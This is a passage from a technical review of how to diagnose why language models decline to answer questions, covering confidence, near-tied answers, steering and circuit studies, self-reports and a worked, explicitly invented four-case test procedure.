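| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 43.8% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 50% | 38% |

Gemma's row is less certain. The model's reported accuracy on attempted questions, 60.5%, fits only if it abstained on 31.2% of all questions and got 27.2% wrong. If those two figures were swapped, the implied accuracy would be 43%.

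Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the models clearly had some idea of the answers they withheld. The declined questions therefore can't all have been four-way ties, but many could have been two-way ties. Few models would seriously consider Golden Gate for an engineering award, and a model tied between the right answer and one plausible wrong answer is right half the time. At an accuracy of 60%, as many as 81% of GPT-4o's declined questions could have been two-way ties of this kind, if it knew the answers to all the others.

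Confidence in phase 1 predicted abstention in phase 2. For GPT-4o, a rise of 0.1 in the chosen answer's probability lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had an effect roughly ten times as large as the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia pages matched the question, or numerical summaries of its wording and topic.

Confidence alone predicted individual abstentions poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming the overall abstention rate for every question and 1 is perfect prediction. The implicit threshold was also gradual, with abstention falling slowly as confidence rose. On the fitted curve with a midpoint of 77% confidence, GPT-4o would still abstain about 38% of the time at 87% confidence.

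The midpoint is somewhat uncertain. The supplement's coefficients put it at 56% (2.746 / 4.871) when confidence is the only predictor, but near 77% when all the predictors are included and the others are at their averages. The difference matters for ties because a leading answer could have a close rival at 56% but not at 77%.

### Steering Gemma's confidence

The steering experiment is important because a correlation between confidence and abstention could come from something that affects both. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which Gemma had given the correct answer far more probability than abstaining (0.64 against 0.12 on average), and the 25 mentioned earlier on which the two were nearly equal. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a vector that they could add to or subtract from Gemma's activations on 500 new questions.

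Averaged over layers 30 to 40, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest steering against confidence, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards confidence. Between the two extremes, accuracy on attempted questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so correct answers rose from about 20% of all questions to 50%. If its other answers stayed the same, Gemma got about half of the additional questions right. That is again twice the rate of random guessing, and it matches the rate expected if two answers were tied.

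The researchers then estimated that 67.1% of the vector's effect came from a shift of probability from abstaining to the best answer, and 26.2% from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given confidence. They concluded that confidence drives abstention directly and that the decision rule stays mostly the same.

The 67.1% figure does not establish that low confidence causes two thirds of abstentions. Gemma used greedy decoding, so it chose the abstention option whenever that option had more probability than the best answer. The researchers measured shifted confidence as the change in the difference between those two probabilities, and that difference determines whether Gemma abstains. Any vector that made the token "5" less likely would therefore score well on this measure.

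There is some evidence that the vector does more than that. Its effect was greatest at layer 31, about halfway through the model, which suggests that it acts on something earlier than the final scores. But the researchers built it by comparing the best answer with abstaining, so we can't use it to tell whether Gemma was undecided between two answers. A vector that made all four answers more likely by the same factor would reduce abstention without changing how likely they are relative to one another.

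### Stated thresholds

In phase 4, the prompt included a confidence threshold, which varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The instructions were to rate confidence silently, answer if the rating was above the threshold, and otherwise choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and phase 1 confidence still helped to predict which questions they declined. For GPT-4o, adding confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

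GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. Its indifference point, the stated threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, was roughly

$$T^* = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

where $C$ is its confidence in percent. At a confidence of 80%, that gives a threshold of 46%, so at any stricter threshold it would usually abstain, even when 80% was well above the line. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats errors as more costly than unnecessary abstentions. The offer of free expert advice may also have encouraged it to abstain. For the same confidence of 80%, the indifference point was 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen and 53.5% for Gemma.

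With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Choosing the prompt this way was reasonable for studying how confidence and thresholds combine, but it overstates how reliably Gemma follows thresholds. Whether Gemma abstains at a given threshold also depends heavily on the paraphrase.

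### From confidence to the answer gap

As in the earlier Gemma example, the probability of the chosen answer doesn't determine the answer gap. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on models that answer questions about music, makes the general point that a score can't identify when a model gives two options similar probabilities if it ignores the probabilities of the other answers.

High probabilities are more informative because they can rule out a near tie. If the best answer has a probability above 0.55, the runner-up has less than 0.45, so the gap exceeds the tolerance of 0.10. At a confidence of 65%, GPT-4o's fitted abstention rate is about 65% with the full set of predictors and about 40% with the coefficients for confidence alone. On either fit, it often declined questions on which its phase 1 answers hadn't been close. The raw probabilities would have been further apart, since temperature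 scaling narrows the gap.

Kumaran and colleagues test the tie reading more directly in their supplement. They recorded Gemma's activations at the colon after "Answer" in phase 1 and used them to predict whether Gemma would abstain in phase 2. They controlled for Gemma's token-based and stated confidence, the four option probabilities, the gap between the top two, and the entropy. The activations still separated abstentions from answers with an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Before they added the controls for the gap, entropy and option probabilities, the AUROC was 0.77.

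Much of what leads Gemma to abstain remains unexplained even after accounting for the probabilities of the answers. The researchers don't know what other information is involved. It isn't knowledge of whether the answer is right, because a probe for correctness added nothing once they had allowed for both kinds of confidence. They also don't report how well the answer gap alone predicts abstention, so near ties could still account for some abstentions.

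Another result gives some support to the idea that a model abstains when its candidate answers are tied. When the abstention option appeared, the leading answer changed on 33% of the questions that Gemma declined but on only 22.5% of those it answered. The figures were 33% and 8% for DeepSeek, and 23% and 10% for Qwen. The leading answer probably changes more easily when the top answers are close in probability, as Park and Lee found when they reordered options. The declined questions may therefore have had smaller gaps between their top answers on average, although a low probability for every option could produce the same pattern.

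These changes also mean that a forced choice may not show which answer leads when the model abstains. In up to a third of the declined questions, the answer that led when the model had to choose no longer led when it abstained.

The phase 2 prompt makes it harder to tell why the model abstained. It included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. Every question did have a correct option, but the warning could lead a model to choose 5 because it had concluded that none of the four options was right. Such an abstention would be a wrong conclusion about the question, like the "Unknown" replies to logic problems, whether or not the options were tied.

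### Recognising a name

A model may also abstain because it doesn't recognise the person or thing in the question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found evidence of this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Steering the model with these features made it refuse questions about names it recognised, or invent facts about unfamiliar names it would otherwise have refused to discuss.

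The researchers trained the autoencoders on the base model, before it had learned to act as a chat assistant, yet the features also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training used a recognition mechanism the base model already had.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, the model refuses by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. When they do so by mistake, the model invents an answer. The evidence includes interventions that produced both refusals and invented answers.

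On this account, a model can abstain without comparing any answers. If someone asks where an obscure footballer was born, the unfamiliar name leaves the default refusal in place, and the model may never compare candidate answers such as Leeds and Bradford. A famous footballer's name could suppress the refusal even if the model has no information about the birthplace and its candidate answers are tied.

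Unfamiliarity with a name could also cause both ties and abstentions, without either causing the other. *Do I Know This Entity?* reports that the recognition features disrupt the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model computes its next token. With fewer facts arriving, the probabilities of the answers might become more even while the model becomes more likely to refuse. A researcher who found more near ties among abstentions would need to compare questions about equally familiar names before concluding that the ties caused the abstentions.

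Recognition alone probably doesn't explain Gemma's abstentions on multiple-choice questions. If a name in the question is unfamiliar, Gemma's activations should already contain that information by the end of the question, before the options appear. But in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, activations at that point predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.60 after all the controls. The AUROC rose to 0.75 after Gemma had processed the options.

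### Information that the model doesn't act on

A model can internally represent that a question has no answer and still give one. In a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,369 questions, a probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind of question) of 97.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions did not indicate that a question lacked an answer.

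The probe may have had an easier task than the figure suggests, because the answerable questions came from existing quizzes and the unanswerable ones came from a separate collection with many hypothetical or subjective questions. A probe could do well by detecting a question's style or subject. Even if it did detect answerability, its success wouldn't show that the model uses the same information when deciding whether to answer.

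Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that affect whether it abstains. They studied the commit-abstain margin in ten models on questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. The margin tended to be higher for answerable questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but on average 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin.

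Their method relies on the fact that a transformer adds together the outputs of its components. These are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately. If $h_k$ is the output of component $k$, and $u_c$ and $u_a$ are the vectors that the output head uses to score the strongest answering and abstaining tokens, the margin is approximately

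$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k (u_c-u_a)\cdot h_k$$

where $\kappa$ is a remainder that comes from no component. Each term shows how far one component pushes the model towards answering or abstaining.

To find the important components, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run, they put pressure on all the gates to close, and the components whose gates stayed open are those that promote answering. In a separate run, they put pressure on all the gates to open, and the components whose gates stayed closed are those that promote abstaining. The researchers call the two groups together the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which made up a median of 5.2% of each model's components.

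The components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the model than those that promote abstaining. According to Nguyen and colleagues, models answer unanswerable questions because the later components often fail to overcome a push towards answering that has already built up. In this account, a model abstains when the later components do overcome that push.

### Testing the circuit

As expected, scaling up the circuit components that promote answering, by a factor of up to three, reduced abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 21.0%, but the models also answered 41.8% of unanswerable questions, up from 29.6%. Scaling up the components that promote abstaining, also as expected, raised abstention on answerable questions to 41.5% and reduced the share of unanswerable questions answered to 19.7%.

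Ablation was harder to interpret. When the researchers removed the components that promote abstaining, 17.1% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and 7.8% changed the other way. Removing the components that promote answering also shifted the models toward answering, although it should have made them abstain more. In that case, 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, and in one model its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.40.

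Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components both promote answers and maintain the distinction between the two kinds of question. This conclusion fits the results, but it also shows why removing a component is a poor way to determine what it contributed to a particular abstention.

The circuit's activity helps identify unnecessary abstentions. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from this activity whether a question was answerable. The network was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin and 69.4% for a similar network using components outside the circuit. It also cut abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. An investigator with an open model could use such a network to check whether an abstention was warranted, but not to find out which answer the model favoured.

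A component's contribution to the margin can't show whether candidate answers are tied either. Suppose "Boston" and "New York" are single tokens with equal logits. A component that adds 1 to both logits raises the margin by 1 and leaves them tied. A component that adds 1 to Boston's logit and subtracts 1 from New York's also raises the margin by 1, but it splits their combined probability 88 to 12 in Boston's favor.

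The same algebra would work for the answer gap if the researcher replaced the two tokens with two candidate answers:

$$z_A-z_B = \kappa' + \sum_k (u_A-u_B)\cdot h_k$$

A sum near zero could come from components that contribute almost nothing to either answer, or from large contributions that cancel out. Telling these cases apart might help separate ignorance from conflicting evidence, which the output distribution alone cannot do. Investigators would need to test this on questions where they already know whether the model lacks evidence or has conflicting evidence, because components can oppose each other for reasons unrelated to evidence.

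### Unclear questions, missing knowledge and policy

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* compares the activations behind different reasons for abstaining. For each reason, the researchers wrote pairs of questions that differ in as little as possible:

- **Unclear question.** "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" could refer to more than one film, while the same question about the 2006 film could not.
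- **Missing knowledge.** One question asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel, and its partner asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*.
- **Policy refusal.** One request is for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, and its partner is for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan.

Averaging the difference in activations over 64 pairs for each reason gave three vectors. Matching the questions avoids much of the problem with the Llama probe, where the two kinds of question could differ in style. Vectors built from unmatched questions had weaker effects on abstention, and random vectors had none.

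Adding the vectors in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B increased abstention, and subtracting them reduced it. Harmful requests were the exception because the model already refused all of them, so adding a vector could not increase abstention further.

The vectors were mostly separate but overlapped slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.16 between unclear questions and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and policy refusals, and 0.09 between unclear questions and policy refusals. Their effects also overlapped. Steering with the vector for missing knowledge or policy refusals changed abstention for both of the other reasons, but steering with the vector for unclear questions changed it for only one of them, missing knowledge.

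In one example, the researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The film has no such character, and at first the model couldn't recall her and didn't name an actress. After the researchers subtracted the vector for policy refusals, the model described her as one of the main characters and answered "Emily Lacey", an actress who doesn't exist.

That example shows that steering can misdiagnose an abstention. If subtracting the policy vector makes an abstention disappear, an investigator might conclude that the model had refused on policy grounds, but here the model lacked the knowledge. Before using the vectors to classify a new case, the investigator would have to compare all three at the same strength on questions with known reasons for abstaining. Even then the results might not carry over to other models or kinds of question, because the researchers tested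 only two small models and used the same kind of question to build the vectors and to test them.

None of the three vectors represents a tie. A researcher could build one that does by averaging the difference in activations between questions with nearly tied answers and questions with a clear leader, matched for subject and commit-abstain margin. If adding that vector brought the answers closer to a tie and increased abstention, this would be some evidence that ties cause abstention. The researcher would have to measure both changes, since the vector might affect abstention in some other way.

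### The model's own account

Asking a model why it abstained is much easier than examining its activations, and there is some reason to think models can report their own confidence. After phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75. But they helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for the token probabilities.

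For GPT-4o, adding the rating raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. For Gemma, the rating was a slightly better predictor than the token probability. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43), so the ratings don't merely duplicate the probabilities.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models have an evaluative signal partly separate from the one that produces their answers. Gemma's activations are consistent with this. A probe could recover both the stated rating and the token probability from the same position. It recovered the rating best around layers 37 to 40, while its recovery of the token probability kept improving up to the last layer. Certain subjects or phrasings may also make a model both rate itself lower and abstain more often. The researchers controlled for the content of the questions, but their summary of that content captured only 23% of the variation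 in the original measurements.

A confidence rating can't establish a tie, because it describes only one answer. A rating of "less than even", which means 40% to 50%, fits both a model that gives Boston and New York 0.45 each and a model that gives Boston 0.45 and spreads the rest over twenty cities.

Explaining an abstention is harder than rating an answer, because the model has to identify what caused its reply. Kumaran and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025) as a demonstration of passive introspection. They also cite *How do LLMs compute verbal confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that models compute a form of confidence while answering, even when not asked to. These results make it more plausible that a model has internal states it can report, but they don't show that its stated reason for an abstention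 is the real one.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* gives an example of how abstaining can differ from having tied candidate answers. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?" The model confidently gave a wrong answer, 1940. When they added the vector for unclear questions, the model wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous because several pieces of legislation existed, and it asked which bill the user meant.

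The stated reason is true, but it was just as true when the model answered 1940. Only the vector had changed, and the explanation leaves it out. The researchers take the example to show that steering changed the model's recognition of uncertainty. If so, the explanation accurately describes a step leading to the abstention, but a reader couldn't tell from it what caused that step.

A model could also report a tie that did not cause its abstention. If it abstains because of an unfamiliar name or a cautious prompt, it could still write that the answer might be Boston or New York, since both are plausible cities. The wording of the follow-up question can also determine the explanation. When Ling and colleagues asked models about their abstentions on logic problems, they gave the models two reasons to choose from, and neither was a tie.

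To measure how informative these explanations are, an investigator can collect abstentions on questions with known conditional splits, ask the model an open-ended question about why it abstained, and count how often its explanation describes being torn between two answers. Suppose this happens for 60% of near ties and 40% of other abstentions. Such an explanation is then 1.5 times as likely after a near tie, and would raise the probability of a near tie from 23%, the figure in the earlier example, to only 31%. If these explanations are equally common in both groups, they are no evidence of a tie.

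## Four abstentions diagnosed step by step

Most of the tests so far only require asking a model the same question many times, so an investigator can diagnose many abstentions without seeing inside the model. The four cases below and their numbers are invented. In each case, an investigator asks a different model which of two medicines, A or B, causes more drowsiness. The prompt lists the options as "1. A", "2. B" and "3. I don't know", and the model replies "I don't know".

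The investigator runs five tests in order:

1. Confirm that the reply is an abstention and that the model wrote it.
2. Reword the abstention option, then delete it without forbidding abstention.
3. Force a choice between A and B, with each listed first in half of the runs.
4. Estimate the answer gap in each order and in the two together.
5. Add a clarification or new evidence, and measure the split and the abstention rate again.

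Changing the option comes before forced choice because a forced prompt both deletes the option and forbids abstention. An investigator who started with forced choice couldn't tell which change had mattered.

| Test | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions in 100 runs, original prompt | 88 | 91 | 84 | 97 |
| Same, option reworded as "Cannot tell" | 86 | 90 | 85 | 96 |
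| Same, option deleted but abstaining still allowed | 63 | 0 | 58 | 95 |
| 450 forced runs, A listed first | 227 A, 223 B | 437 A, 13 B | 428 A, 22 B | 441 A, 9 B |
| 450 forced runs, B listed first | 225 A, 225 B | 436 A, 14 B | 22 A, 428 B | 441 A, 9 B |
| A's share of all 900 forced runs | 50.2% | 97% | 50% | 98% |

### Confirming the abstention

"I don't know" counts as an abstention because it commits to neither medicine. "Probably A, but ask a pharmacist" would not count, since it commits to A, although a grader with a broad definition, like the one Kirichenko and colleagues used, might still accept it as an abstention.

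A refusal may also come from something other than the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal in its service. Separate classifiers can cut off a reply and label it a refusal, input checks can return an error, and the model itself can refuse in ordinary text. Only a refusal that the model wrote is evidence about its output distribution, and the model wrote the reply in all four cases here. A reply cut off by a classifier still arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Continuing the same conversation after a cut-off brings more refusals, which is one more reason to start every run afresh.

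### Case 1: a near tie

The answer gap over all 900 forced runs is 4/900, or 0.004, with a 90% interval of about ±0.055. The whole interval lies within the tolerance of 0.10, so the answers pass the equivalence test for a near tie. They also pass in each order separately, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.09 when A is listed first and from −0.08 to +0.08 when B is listed first, so the overall near tie is not the result of opposite preferences in the two orders cancelling out.

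The split between the two answers when the model is forced to choose may differ from the split when it was allowed to abstain. Still, in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's forced answer remained its leading answer on 82% of questions when the prompt offered abstention. A direct check would use only answers to the original prompt. At 12 answers per 100 runs, collecting 860 answers would take about 7,200 runs. Anyone with access to token probabilities could instead read the two options' probabilities under that prompt.

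The investigator then adds "at the usual adult dose" to the question, and the split stays even, so the unstated dose does not explain it. Another missing detail, such as the patient's age, might still explain the even split.

### Case 2: an effect of the prompt

This model abstained in 91 of 100 runs when "I don't know" was on the list and in none when it was deleted, although the shorter prompt still allowed abstaining. With no abstentions in 100 runs, the true abstention rate for the shorter prompt is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. A also leads by 0.94 in forced choice, regardless of which medicine is listed first. The listed option therefore caused the abstentions, and the candidate answers were not close to tied.

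Any third option might have had this effect. Replacing "I don't know" with a third medicine would test that, as long as the instructions no longer mention uncertainty.

The abstention option's probability alone would not have been enough to reach this diagnosis. Ling and colleagues found that the probability of "UNKNOWN" was almost the same on logic problems where Olmo 3 7B abstained when offered that option as on problems it got wrong even without it. Changing the temperature wouldn't have helped much either. In their tests, raising it from 0 to 2.0 increased abstention by at most 7.4 percentage points.

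### Case 3: two lopsided splits that average to a tie

The model picks whichever medicine comes first 95% of the time, so the answer gap is 0.90 in each order and neither prompt produces a tie. The two orders combined total 450 to 450, which would pass the equivalence test as easily as case 1. Because the original prompt listed A first, the best guess at the split behind that abstention is 95 to 5 in favour of A.

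Habits like this are common in some settings. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between two texts, and reports that the order of the texts decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%.

Large models look much steadier on exam questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer in each of four positions in turn and recorded how far accuracy moved. With a plain prompt in English, it moved by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 15.3 for the smallest Qwen3 model. When the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy again moved by 3.6 points in English, but by 20.8 in Chinese. These figures are averages over thousands of questions, and a strong model knows the answer to most of them, so the average can be small even if position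 has a large effect on the few questions where the model has no clear favourite.

Park and Lee found that order matters most on those questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) and *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) report similar patterns. The symmetry of case 3 is also evidence of a tie. If listing a medicine first multiplied its odds by 19 and the model otherwise favoured A by 70 to 30, A would get 98% when listed first and 11% when listed second. Provided that position multiplies the odds by a constant, the observed 95% and 5% imply that the model has no preference between the medicines themselves.

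The investigator can also separate the effect of position from that of label by keeping the order and swapping the numbers, so that the list reads "2. A" and then "1. B". Chawla and colleagues dealt with labels by giving their items random identifiers. To rule out any effect of order, the investigator can ask about each medicine alone, as *Consider, Then Choose* does with its options, and compare the answers.

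The bias doesn't always favour the first option. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to pick the last option on questions of preference, but much less so on factual ones. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that models judging answers to questions about videos avoided the last option in 21 of 22 combinations of model and test.

### Case 4: a clear answer that the model withholds

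A gets 98% in both orders, so the candidate answers are not nearly tied. The model also abstains in at least 95 of 100 runs under every wording that permits abstention, which rules out the listed option to abstain as the main cause. The model may have a high threshold for answering, or it may be refusing to give medical advice.

A confidence threshold is a more plausible explanation than the 98% figure suggests. With the temperature scaling used for GPT-4o, 98% becomes about 72%, which is below that model's implicit threshold of 77%. To test this explanation, the investigator can tell the model to answer whenever it is at least 50% confident. A large drop in abstention would support the explanation, but no drop would be only weak evidence against it, since many models barely respond to stated thresholds.

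A harmless question of the same form and difficulty, such as which of two fabrics shrinks more in the wash, would test the policy explanation. If the model has an equally clear favourite there and gives it, the medical subject probably matters. The 900 forced answers are some evidence against a firm policy, because the model answered when the prompt required it, but they don't rule out a weaker policy.

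The investigator could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether it would refuse the question on safety grounds. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) reports that well-calibrated models predict their own refusals with near-perfect accuracy when they are confident. But predicting a refusal is easier than explaining one, so this test is most useful for comparing the model's predictions for the medical question and the fabric question.

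A researcher with access to the weights could look for the difference inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used matched sets of questions and concluded that the two types of refusal share a commitment to refuse and then diverge. Only the parts that differ might help diagnose case 4, and ordinary requests may be messier than the study's controlled set of questions.

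### Did the near tie cause the abstention?

Case 1 shows that there was a near tie, but not that the near tie made the model abstain. The model might respond "I don't know" to every question about side effects, as the model in case 4 perhaps does, and the near tie on this question might be a coincidence.

To find out, the investigator has to change only the gap. Adding evidence that favours one medicine should change it, but any added text may affect abstention. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that extra context made models less able to abstain, even when it was not enough to answer the question. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024) found that irrelevant context could change how well models abstained. So the test also needs irrelevant text of equal length for comparison.

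The test also needs a version with relevant evidence that favors neither answer, since a model might start answering just because it has a study to cite. The investigator can describe two trials of the same size and change only which medicine caused more drowsiness in each. Here are invented results for case 1.

| Text added to the prompt | A's share in forced choice | Abstentions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
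| None | 50% | 88 |
| Irrelevant text about packaging | 50% | 81 |
| One trial favouring A and one favouring B | 51% | 76 |
| Two trials favouring A | 91% | 34 |
| Two trials favouring B | 10% | 37 |

The abstention rate is 42 points lower in the two trials favouring A than in the mixed trials, with a margin of error of about 13 points. This is a better measure of the gap's effect than the 54-point fall between the first row and the fourth, because some of that fall also occurs when the gap doesn't change. The 42-point difference would be good evidence that the near tie contributes to the abstentions. It isn't the only cause, since the model still abstains in about a third of runs when one answer is far ahead.

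If abstention had also fallen to about 35 in the mixed trials, the model would have been answering while its candidate answers were still level. This would mean it had abstained earlier for lack of some kind of evidence, rather than for lack of a leading answer.

Even the favourable result doesn't show whether the model abstains because two answers are level or because its best answer is below a threshold. With only two candidates, an answer gap of $g$ means that the leading answer has a share of $(1+g)/2$. Widening the gap therefore necessarily raises the model's confidence in its best answer, so more runs can't separate the two explanations.

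Separating those explanations requires a third candidate answer. One version of a question could give the three candidates probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and another could give them 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. The leading answer has the same probability in both, but the gap between the top two grows from 0 to 0.17. If the model abstains equally often on both versions, the leading answer's probability explains the abstentions better than the tie does. Finding texts that produce these probabilities would take trial and error, and the texts would need the same controls.

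### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading replies. Grey-box access gives some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access gives the weights and activations. Each level includes the one before, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes.

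| Access | What the investigator can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | How often the model abstains under each wording, how it splits when forced, whether order decides the answer, and whether added evidence changes abstention | The split under the original prompt if the model almost never answers it |
| Token probabilities | Also the split and the commit-abstain margin under the original prompt, without hundreds of runs, if the relevant tokens are in the returned list | The split of a reasoning model, which still takes many full runs, and the reason for an even split |
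| Model weights | Also the exact logits, and whether changing particular activations changes the gap or the abstention rate | Whether a change that works under activation steering is what happened in the original run |

All five tests, including the causal one, can be done with text alone, but they are often difficult in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that rate limits can keep evaluators from getting statistically significant results, and 900 forced runs for a single question could exceed a small allowance. Token probabilities would make many of those runs unnecessary, if the service returns them for that model. Safeguards around a deployed model can also hide what the model would do without them.

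### What to report

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators who revise a test to record what they changed, why, and how the results moved. It also tells them to check automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample. The document is about capability tests, but the advice fits here, where the diagnosis depends on a series of altered prompts. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency, adds that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions or misstate the uncertainty. For a diagnosed abstention, a report should state:

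- the model version, the decoding settings and the full text of every prompt, with the reason for each change;
- the rule for counting a reply as an abstention, and how often a human reader agreed with any automatic grader;
- the number of runs and of abstentions under each wording;
- the forced counts for each order as well as the total;
- the tolerance, when the investigator chose it, and the interval for the answer gap;
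- the result of the causal test with its controls, or the fact that nobody ran one.
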